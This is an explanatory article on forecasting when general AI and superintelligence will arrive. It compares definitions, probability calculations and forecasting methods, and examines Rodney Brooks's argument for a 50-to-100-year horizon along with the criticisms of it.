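# Forecasting when general machine intelligence will arrive, and the case for 50 to 100 years

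## What is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. Officials, investors and research funders use timelines to judge how soon they need to be ready.

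Some people expect superintelligence to be 50 to 100 years away. One way to reach that figure is a staged forecast: list the remaining steps, estimate how long each will take, and add up the estimates. Others use the same method with different steps and durations and get less than ten years. The gap is partly due to real disagreement about how AI will develop. But people are also forecasting different events, and a reader can sort out that difference before looking at any evidence about progress.

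### What counts as arrival

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions have multiplied since. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI framework, which treats AGI as a matter of degree and grades systems on how capable and how general they are. A "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. This seems a sensible way to describe systems, but a forecaster still has to pick a level to give a date for AGI's arrival.

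One of the more concrete thresholds for general machine intelligence comes from psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of test results, weight each at 10%, and adapt human tests for machines. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Both models are now old, so their scores are little guide to today's systems. The paper's warning still applies, however, that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and still work like a person with amnesia. *Definitional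 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this approach for specifying exactly which humans to compare the machine with, but identifies one gap, which is that nobody has settled whether performance under human prompting is enough.

Other definitions compare machines with human workers. AI Impacts, a research group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful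 non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour and still qualify.

Suppose a company sells a system that clears this bar in law, accounting, engineering and every other desk occupation, and charges $300 for work a person would do for $100. The system is AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and its price is well under the limit that definition allows. It is not HLMI, because it costs more than the worker and cannot lay bricks. If it also retains nothing about a client after a job ends and has to reread the files, it loses the points for memory storage and is not AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition either.

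Even specialists switch between these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the authors checked and revised it. The review uses "HLMI" in one place for machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another for systems that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. The median date it quotes for HLMI, 2047, is for the stricter definition.

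Some forecasts don't say what would count as general machine intelligence. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its predictions of October 2026 with "AGI 2027". In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) objects that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade it a year later.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, whose essay *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises for Russian readers, requires it to reliably outperform large groups of specialists on tasks that take people years. A system might outperform every individual chemist but not a drug company's research division. It is unclear how much longer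 this higher standard would take to reach, since Genewein also thinks that running AGI faster and in more copies may be enough to reach some forms of superintelligence.

The milestones also need not arrive in a fixed order. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "recursive AI", which can carry out the entire AI research and development cycle without people, and "replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than humans. They note that such systems can arrive before or after AGI. A forecaster who treats AGI as a prerequisite for the other milestones is therefore assuming that it comes first.

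### Capability, deployment and social change

A date also depends on which part of an arrival it marks. Sarma and colleagues separate three:

- **Capability existence** is the first time a system with the ability exists anywhere, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment** is the point at which people have built the ability into widely used products or workflows.
- **Societal transformation onset** is the point at which AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

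The lags between them can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch), and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed its own adoption. But a company may keep a finished system to itself for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Since the lag could be months or decades, forecasters can't convert a capability date into a transformation date by adding a fixed number of years. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

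A forecast of 50 to 100 years conflicts with a shorter one only if both predict the same event. Someone who doubts that machines will run most of the economy before 2090 does not necessarily disagree with someone who expects a superintelligent system in a laboratory in 2035.

Some definitions partly specify whether a forecast concerns capability or deployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on the market, which rules out systems that exist only in a laboratory. HLMI concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Full automation of labour also concerns capability, since it is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. Respondents to the same AI Impacts survey put it at 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat that later date as including deployment, but the survey question was about when occupations become automatable.

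### Reading the numbers

A full timeline gives the probability that the system will arrive in each year. The running total up to any year is the chance that it will have arrived by then, and the median date is the year in which that total reaches 50%. Two forecasters can share a median even if one is nearly sure of the decade and the other spreads the probability over a century. The range of years between the 25% and 75% marks, which holds half of the probability, is much wider for the second forecaster.

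The running total may never reach 100%, and the remainder is the chance that the system does not arrive within the period, or ever. When the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 3.9% answered that AGI cannot be built, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). A forecaster who gives arrival less than an even chance has no median date.

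Many published dates leave this remainder out, because they are conditional: they state when something will happen if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a good case to practise on. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median year of 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall chance for a given year, multiply:

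chance by year *t* = (chance of arrival before 2100) × (chance by year *t*, given arrival before 2100)

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates what the panel answered. If the overall probability of AGI rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% around 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers. In addition, the question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and they might not agree until some years after it does.

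Forecasts can also depend on conditions in the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a reader gives 2027 a 60% chance on that assumption, but also sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past 2027. The reader's overall probability for 2027 should then be two-thirds of 60%, or 40%.

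### Three ways to produce a timeline

In a staged forecast, the forecaster divides the path to the endpoint into stages and estimates how long each will take. The stages might be AI taking over the coding at an AI company, then the research, then all other cognitive work. Critics can see every assumption and challenge each one separately, but the answer depends heavily on how the forecaster chooses the stages. Leaving out a stage makes the date too early, and including one that overlaps with its neighbour, or that nobody needs to complete, makes it too late.

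Surveys ask people for a date or a probability without modelling how AI will develop. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish on AI, while the Forecasting Research Institute also includes skilled forecasters. Websites such as Metaculus pool predictions from anyone who wants to take part. A survey can gather much knowledge that no single model contains, but respondents may have different ideas of how AI will develop, or none. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting website needs a criterion somebody can check, which narrows the target and probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

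A trend-based forecast extends a measured series until it reaches a threshold. For example, the research group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours in three doublings, or 21 months. The calculation is easy, but it is harder to know whether the doubling will continue, and harder still to know which task length, if any, amounts to AGI.

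In practice forecasters mix these. Lifland and colleagues set out milestones as a staged forecaster would, then date them largely by extending recent trends.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of their update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a conditional forecast of 2050. The roboticist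 Rodney Brooks thinks in terms of a century.

Forecasters also revise these dates. As recently as December 2025, Hassabis was saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). A timeline therefore needs the date of the forecast, along with the definition and the conditions.

The 50-to-100-year forecast is for when the first superintelligent system will exist, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Judging that horizon starts with the best case for it, stage by stage. It then requires checking whether those are the right stages, estimating how long each should take, and adding up the estimates while preserving their uncertainty. The stretch between general intelligence and superintelligence needs its own estimate. The next step is to compare the forecast with expert surveys and forecasting panels, and then with measured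 trends. The last is to score the forecast as its dates pass, before deciding how much of the long horizon the evidence supports.

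## The argument for 50 to 100 years, stage by stage

The fullest case for a long horizon comes from Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who has spent decades building and selling robots. In 2018 he published a four-part essay on what researchers must work out before they can build a machine as intelligent as a person. In the first part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he guesses that this will take "a hundred years, or more", then allows for two hundred or five hundred, and ends at "hundreds of years".

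Those figures are all for human-level AI, and he thinks superintelligence is further off. So someone who cites him in support of 50 to 100 years for superintelligence expects it sooner than he does. His essay is worth reading closely because he names the things he thinks are missing, and a reader can check them.

### Why it might take a century

Brooks starts with other problems that have taken decades or longer. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually worked in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use, and detection still took another 48 years. Controlled nuclear fusion, as Brooks puts it, has been forty years away for well over sixty years. People tried for millennia to turn lead into gold, with an obvious financial motive. The P versus NP problem in computer science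 (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check) requires no engineering to solve, yet it had been open for 47 years when he wrote.

These cases show that money, motive and available parts don't guarantee fast progress. But Brooks chose them because they were slow. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938 and had a working reactor by the end of 1942, and a list of similar examples would suggest a much shorter timeline. Without a reason to think that intelligence is more like fusion than fission, the precedents show only that a century is possible.

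Brooks's better reason is the number of missing pieces. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he argues that AI lacks at least a hundred things, while the early aviators lacked only a way to control the aircraft. He is answering people who often remind him that Lord Kelvin dismissed heavier-than-air flight less than a decade before the Wright brothers flew, and who suggest that AI too might be one insight away. Finding a hundred missing pieces would take a century if researchers found one a year, or if they worked on ten at a time and spent a decade on each. The count alone doesn't give a date, but it makes a single breakthrough look less likely to be enough.

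To make "human-level" concrete, Brooks describes two jobs. In the first, a robot cares for an ageing man in his own home for ten or twenty years. It has to recognise his relatives, follow his speech as he loses words, and lift him out of bed without hurting him. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to respect that. In the second, a planner that exists only as software must design a dialysis ward for a hospital, working out the layout, machines, staffing and flow of patients as though nobody had designed one before.

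The planner is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. A system could greatly exceed the best humans in every cognitive field without doing physical work such as lifting someone out of bed.

### Competence and performance

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, is not much persuaded by rapid progress on tests because he distinguishes a machine's performance, or how well it does a particular task, from competence, the general understanding that a person who did the task equally well would have. Chess programs on laptops outrank every human player, but the programs he describes couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and they could teach people only by playing against them.

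Another of his examples is a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program did not represent how a baby's parts fit together, so it might have given the same label to a collage of eyes and feet in the wrong places. It would also have been useless for telling a robot where to hold the bottle.

In 2014 a Google program captioned a photograph as a group of young people playing Frisbee. A person who could write that caption could also say roughly how far people throw a Frisbee, whether anyone can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. Brooks points out that the program could answer none of these questions. Observers who saw the caption credited the program with everything they would expect of a person, and so thought human-level AI was much closer than it was.

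People make the same mistake with exams. Brooks recalls in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* that in 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that outperformed MIT undergraduates in first-year calculus. That did not mean a program would soon earn an MIT degree. Examiners can assume that a human who passes knows much of the surrounding subject, and they have no reason to test what every human student can do.

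This is a good argument against predicting a date from a test score. It is a weaker argument for a long timeline, because it doesn't show how long competence takes to arrive. The Frisbee example is also out of date. Present-day language models answer all of those questions easily, and this didn't require research specifically on Frisbees. Training on enormous amounts of text closed that gap, along with many others, in about a decade.

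### Seven things that were hard in 2018

The third part of the essay lists seven abilities that AI systems mostly lacked: perceiving the world as people do, handling objects, reading a book, diagnosing and repairing things, relating maps to how people and robots move, writing and debugging programs, and bonding with humans. Brooks says he could have chosen many others.

Brooks's evidence is strongest for the physical items. A few strips of black and white tape on a stop sign made one vision system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs aren't. People see a red object as red in very different light because their vision evolved to correct for the difference, and Brooks thinks human perception depends on perhaps a hundred such tricks. The robot gripper that his company was selling in 2017 had the same basic mechanism as the one he had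 programmed at Stanford forty years earlier. He adds that a person using a cheap plastic grabber to reach a high shelf is more dexterous than any robot hand, which suggests that better fingers would not be enough. He was more hopeful about maps, since video games already simulate movement through imagined spaces.

Reading a book is hard for a machine because writers leave out whatever they expect every reader to know. Diagnosing a fault seems to require something similar, a loose mental simulation of what might have gone wrong. Brooks warns that demonstrations can mislead. When a robot assembles IKEA furniture on video, graduate students have usually unpacked the parts months before and rerun the program until it worked. A household robot would have to notice the delivery, carry the boxes up the steps, open them without damaging anything, and find and understand the instructions, all in a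 house it had never seen.

The bonding item is the most speculative. In 2000 Cynthia Breazeal, then his student, finished a robot head called Kismet that made eye contact and responded to tone of voice. One volunteer held a fairly coherent conversation with it, although it understood no English and spoke only nonsense. People may bond with a machine long before it understands them, so it isn't clear that this item requires much intelligence.

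Programming has gone very differently from what Brooks expected. In 2018 he wrote that AI systems able to read, debug and improve code were about as far away as possible, "like not even in the same galaxy". He took a short routine that reverses a list, replaced the meaningful names with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One guessed only that it stepped through a list, while the other worked out that it reversed one. He said that an AI that could understand the routine would be in every programmer's tools. Such assistants are now common. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts that coding assistants have made real progress, though he calls this a narrow use.

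The item may be narrow, but losing it weakens the case for a long forecast. Brooks included it to answer people who expect an AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code. He argued that no AI could understand even a few lines from a simple text editor, and that argument no longer holds. Self-improvement might still be slow for other reasons, such as the time that experiments take. But the people who expect AI to speed up the remaining research have a much better case than they had in 2018.

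### Four goals borrowed from children

The last part of the essay turns these difficulties into goals. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, distrusts formal tests because researchers learn to game them. He wants people to judge a system after spending a long time with it, as they would judge a child they knew well. He asks for:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old, who can tell that an odd new object is a chair, see that a rock would do as a seat, and recognise giraffes for life after seeing one drawing of one
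- the language understanding of a four-year-old, who can follow several minutes of conversation, cope with unfinished sentences and strong accents, and tell whose turn it is to speak
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that other people can hold false beliefs

Psychologists test that last ability with a story. Someone sees a toy elephant in box A and leaves the room, and the experimenter moves the elephant to box B. When asked where the person will look for it, a child who understands false beliefs says box A.

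Brooks also wants all this in an agent that continues to exist over time. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol without any notion that it was playing a game or that people exist. Brooks repeats a remark from the time that Lee had a cup of coffee to support him and AlphaGo had 200 engineers. He thinks AI systems first need to be able to look after themselves and understand the world they live in. A robot vacuum cleaner looks after itself to a very small degree when it finds its charger as its battery runs low.

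Progress on the four goals has been uneven. An observer in 2026 might reasonably say that the language goal is nearly complete while the dexterity goal has barely been started. Brooks acknowledges that language models are more proficient in language than he expected, but he says they lack long-term context because they can't update their memory beyond the text they are currently processing. He hasn't changed his view on dexterity, and he expects the hands of robots in real use to remain "pathetic" by human standards beyond 2036.

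### The dates he committed to

On 1 January 2018 Brooks also published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to review every year until 2050. Three of them form a ladder towards human-level intelligence:

| Rung | Earliest date |
|---|---|
| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | after 1 January 2050 |

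These dates are lower limits, so the prediction about the dog-like robot would be right whether the robot appeared in 2049 or 2300. The dates rule out a robot with a child's understanding before 2050, but they can't by themselves support any upper limit. All three predictions were still open when Brooks reviewed his list in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

Brooks sets dates like these by asking how much of a technology already exists. If nobody has shown it working in a laboratory, he treats it as very far off, even if the physics allows it. If there are prototypes, he expects it somewhat sooner. If people already use versions of it at scale and the remaining changes are gradual, it may arrive fairly soon. He called electric cars easy because manufacturers had a century of experience with brakes, seats and windscreen wipers. A hyperloop, which would send passengers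 through a tube in sealed capsules, needed new inventions at every point.

By this standard, human-level AI was far off. Brooks estimated that the field was less than 1% of the way there, with no real ideas for getting to 5%, and then admitted that he had made the percentages up. That is acceptable in a blog post, but it means his method gives no way to convert the remaining distance into years.

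Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published papers about it. He now counts that prediction as correct, because large language models arrived in 2023 and the paper behind them had appeared in June 2017, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. If one of the best-informed people in the field could get the timing right without knowing what was coming, a list of stages drawn up in 2018 may have left out the method that completes several of them.

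### Four time scales

Brooks returned to the question of speed in August 2026 with *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which argues that forecasters go wrong by confusing four processes that run at different speeds.

Research is the stage that matters most for the arrival of a first superintelligent system. A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some ideas take much longer. After that, major refinements often appear every six months or so, and someone who starts watching then will think the whole field moves at that pace. Brooks traces today's language models from the first computational model of neurons in 1943, through a dominant version in 1960, to the breakthrough in image labelling in 2012, and counts about sixty years of research in all.

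The length of a stage depends on where the count starts. Counting from the June 2017 paper, OpenAI took about five and a half years to release ChatGPT, in November 2022. Neither starting point is wrong, but a forecaster who thinks the key idea for a stage already exists should assume a much shorter stage than one who thinks nobody has had it yet.

Hype can spread in months. Brooks says that no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents in mid-2025, and that a year later it was hard to find an AI advertisement on a bus about anything else. He doesn't say how long hype typically takes to spread. Its speed matters to him because people mistake it for the speed of the technology.

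Deployment at scale usually takes software twenty years or more, even though extra copies cost almost nothing. The free operating system Linux dates from 1991, and according to Brooks, Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. By August 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, was licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars.

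In 1985, Brooks and a group in Toulouse independently described how a robot can correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. Brooks writes in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the method took about thirty years to start becoming practical, with hundreds of people working on it.

Reshaping the economy is the slowest of the four stages. Brooks says that domestic electricity, commercial aviation and container shipping each took more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to do it.

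A reader commented that these cycles seem to be getting shorter, and that generative AI might compress fifty years into ten. Brooks replied that this is the mistake of thinking that this time is different, and that people made it about every example in his essay. That's a reasonable default, but it's a weak answer to someone with evidence, because people can measure whether the cycles have shortened. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which at least suggests that some kinds of adoption are much faster than they were.

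### The argument as five stages

Brooks never combines his goals into an arrival date, but his texts contain the parts of a staged forecast. This section uses them to reconstruct a simple version of the 50-to-100-year argument, which the rest of this reference can use as an example.

The argument has five stages. The first four are Brooks's four childhood goals, and the fifth is combining them in one agent that lasts, learns and looks after itself. Each stage is assumed to take ten to twenty years, the time Brooks allows for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

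| Stage | Years elapsed, at 10 per stage | Years elapsed, at 20 per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | 10 | 20 |
| Language understanding of a four-year-old | 20 | 40 |
| Manual dexterity of a six-year-old | 30 | 60 |
| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | 40 | 80 |
| All four in one lasting agent | 50 | 100 |

Counting from 2026, the last stage ends between 2076 and 2126. The forecast is for when the first system will exist, so it rightly excludes time for deployment.

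A defender can argue that the total is cautious. Brooks allows ten to twenty years for an ordinary research idea, and he says that some take far longer. Five stages is also a short list for someone who thinks that at least a hundred things are missing. The order has some logic too, since it is hard to handle objects you can't recognise, or to understand people without following what they say.

But the sum works only if several things are true:

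1. Every stage is necessary. If a system can become superintelligent without being able to tie shoelaces, the dexterity stage shouldn't be there.
2. No stage is complete, or even partly complete, at the start.
3. Researchers finish each stage before they begin the next.
4. The pace stays constant, so that the fifth stage takes as long as the first even if AI is by then doing much of the research.
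5. An agent that completes the last stage is superintelligent, or becomes so almost immediately.

Brooks's own writing gives little support to some of these. He urged researchers to make progress on all four goals, and he never said that the goals had to be pursued one at a time. He also gives a reason to doubt the last item, which would make the date later. He says that a system with all four abilities would have come only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence, and even less of the way to superintelligence. If he's right, the stages in the reconstruction end well before the point whose date they are meant to estimate.

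The language stage is the obvious problem for the claim that no stage is complete. That claim was defensible in 2018, but a defender now has to argue that fluent language models still lack some essential part of a four-year-old's understanding, and that supplying it will take as long as building the whole ability from nothing.

### Unsolved research problems

One argument for a long timeline, made on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, is that unsolved research problems stand in the way of AGI, including continual learning, data efficiency and hierarchical planning. If each problem needs a new idea, companies can't solve them just by buying more computers. Nobody can schedule new ideas, and AGI would not arrive until the last one was found.

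Continual learning means learning from experience after training ends. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Tuesday, but a language model's parameters stay the same unless someone retrains it. The evidence for this gap is good. Continual learning is the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Brooks independently says that its absence keeps language models from being coherent long-term companions. He thinks they will need something like a memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

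Data efficiency means learning from few examples. The child who needs one drawing of a giraffe is far more efficient than a model that needs much of the internet. Hierarchical planning means breaking a distant goal into smaller goals, breaking those down again, and revising the upper levels of the plan when something fails lower down. The planner of the dialysis ward would have to decide where the treatment rooms go before placing the machines, then move the rooms if the plumbing couldn't reach the machines.

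This list suits forecasts of superintelligence better than the childhood goals do, because it leaves out manual dexterity. It also fits Brooks's view of the next decade. He notes that the cost of training gives companies an enormous incentive to replace today's artificial neurons and learning methods, and he expects many interesting demonstrations but no clear winner by 2036.

The immediate objection is that even a correct list of unsolved problems doesn't show how long they will take to solve, which could be five years or fifty. One method might also solve several of them at once, as training on text produced translation, working code and sensible answers about Frisbees. Or engineers might get around a problem without solving it. A system that writes notes and reads them back later hasn't learned the way a person does, but that may be good enough for some jobs. How far notes can replace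 learning is probably the central question for continual learning, and people can test it.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue for long delays on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own limits on how fast it can go. Even if a model does well on a benchmark, a hospital has to find out how it fails, change how staff work, and settle who is liable before letting it make decisions about patients. Faster chips do little to speed that up.

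Brooks's examples support the case for a long timeline. Engineers finished IPv6 in 1996 to replace an internet addressing system that was going to run out of addresses. No technical obstacle prevented the switch, yet Brooks reports that 99% of traffic still used the old system in 2014. Robotaxis show how much work can remain after a product seems finished. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. Brooks describes how the backlog of requests left cars blocking intersections.

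Someone could also reach a figure of about a century by adding these stages together: ten to twenty years of research, at least twenty to reach scale and at least fifty to reshape the economy. The total is 80 years or more if each stage begins only when the previous one ends. Brooks doesn't add these figures either, and the total would date a transformed economy rather than the first superintelligent system.

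Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world also limits how fast AI itself can improve, because some knowledge comes only from use. Developers of self-driving cars had to put cars on roads to discover rare situations the cars couldn't handle, and each round of improvement depended on the previous round of driving. If superintelligence requires that sort of experience in medicine, business and government, slow adoption would delay superintelligence too.

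Critics reply that this limit varies greatly between fields. A developer can check a mathematical proof or software without waiting for a hospital to change its procedures, and AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments on computers. So the argument is plausible for a system that has to outdo people at running a hospital, but much less convincing for one that only has to outdo them at AI research. Whether the second system could then quickly learn to do other work is a separate dispute.

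## Choosing the stages and estimating how long each takes

The 50-to-100-year forecast based on Brooks's goals comes from listing five stages and allowing ten to twenty years for each. An error in either the list or the time allowed could move the date by decades, though the list is easier to check.

### What makes a good stage

Each stage should be necessary for reaching the endpoint. One way to check is to imagine a system that meets the endpoint's definition but lacks the ability that the stage requires. A system could be superintelligent without the dexterity in Brooks's goal, so that stage should be removed when the endpoint is superintelligence, which shortens the estimate from 50–100 years to 40–80.

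Each stage should be defined clearly enough that people who disagree about the forecast can still agree on whether a system has reached it. "Learns continually" is too vague. A much better definition is "learns a skill on one job and can still use it on another job a month later, without anyone retraining the system", because someone could set up the two jobs and test it.

The stages should also be distinct, or the forecaster will count the same work twice. Brooks's language and social goals overlap. Children show that they understand false beliefs largely by following a story and answering a question about it, so a system that can do this has met much of the language goal.

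A stage should describe what a system can do, leaving open how it does it. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists learning from video, but video is only one source of knowledge about how the world behaves. If a system got the same knowledge from simulations, nobody would need to complete that stage, and a forecast that included it would be too long.

### How a list goes wrong

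Even a careful list of stages can fail, because people often learn what an ability involves only by building it. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, gives chess as one example in *The AI Progress Paradox*. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess, since the only chess players they knew were human. Programmers then wrote decent chess programs that searched through possible moves and had very little to do with general intelligence. A forecaster who had listed "plays chess well" as a stage on the way to AGI would have marked it complete when most of the work was still left to do.

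Chess also illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to include an unnecessary stage. Someone who assumed a computer would need general reasoning to beat the world champion would have predicted the win decades too late, because the programs won without it.

Exams cause the same problem. Newman thinks that five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said that a top score on the AP Biology exam, which American high-school students take, required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 apparently got a top score with shallow reasoning and a huge store of knowledge, so in Brooks's terms it had the performance without the competence.

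Newman noticed that AI was passing only tests that a new employee could have attempted within five minutes of starting the job, and that none required a long process of drafting and revision. Several such successes may all demonstrate the same ability, so a forecaster should check a stage with a test that differs from those AI has already passed. AI has progressed to longer tasks since Newman wrote. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

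A list can also be too short because nobody can see some of the stages yet. Driverless cars gave promising results in a 2007 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Sixteen years later they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but Newman still didn't consider them ready for general use. On the road they had encountered fire hoses, faded lane markings and people who put traffic cones on their bonnets to confuse them. One car stopped in wet concrete. Nobody could have listed most of these problems at the start, because the early cars didn't drive well enough to run into them. Forecasters can allow for this by adding a stage for problems nobody has found yet, though they can only guess its length.

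### Missing abilities or research tasks

Most lists of stages name abilities that AI lacks. Bharath Ramsundar, in Deep Forest's *15 Years to AGI?*, names five. He was very sceptical about AGI for years, but now thinks there is a slightly better than even chance that fifteen years of well-funded research would achieve it. His standard is that AGI shouldn't routinely make mistakes that a ten-year-old would find silly. Current models fail this standard in his work on chemical synthesis, where he and his colleagues had to build checks to stop language models from adding carbon atoms that came from nowhere.

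His list does only moderately well on the four tests:

| Ability | How it does as a stage |
|---|---|
| Robust common sense | Probably necessary, but it is hard to show that no silly mistakes remain |
| Intuitive physics | Overlaps with common sense, and he suggests training in simulated worlds for both |
| Embodiment | Unnecessary for a purely cognitive endpoint |
| Long-term planning | Good, if the forecaster specifies how long the plan must run |
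| Continual learning | Good, unless written notes turn out to be an adequate substitute |

Ramsundar concedes that a critic could reasonably call a system without a body AGI, but argues that the constraints of having a body may help AI develop. That makes embodiment a possible route to AGI, not a requirement. Planning and continual learning, the two strongest entries in the table, are also the only two that clearly appear among the forum post's six problems. If different people list the same stage, that is some evidence that the stage is real, although they may all have been reading the same things.

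A second kind of list consists of the parts of AI research that people hand over to AI. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, counts a system as AGI once it could affordably take over more than 95% of the economy's work from people, even in jobs that don't exist yet. He thinks the most important question about when AGI will arrive is probably how much AI is accelerating AI research. In his fast scenario, AI becomes superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding problems, then does most of the work of designing, running and evaluating experiments, while people still set the research agenda. In his slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the people looking for new ideas, and AGI has not arrived by 2035. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is also a stage of this kind.

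Outsiders may not be able to see how much of a company's research AI is doing. Newman therefore lists signs of fast progress that the public can check:

- Reasoning improves on problems with no clear right answer, as well as in mathematics and code.
- AI agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision, work for hours in open environments and resist attempts to trick them.
- Ordinary users, beyond the early adopters, can put AI to work much as they would a new employee.
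- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

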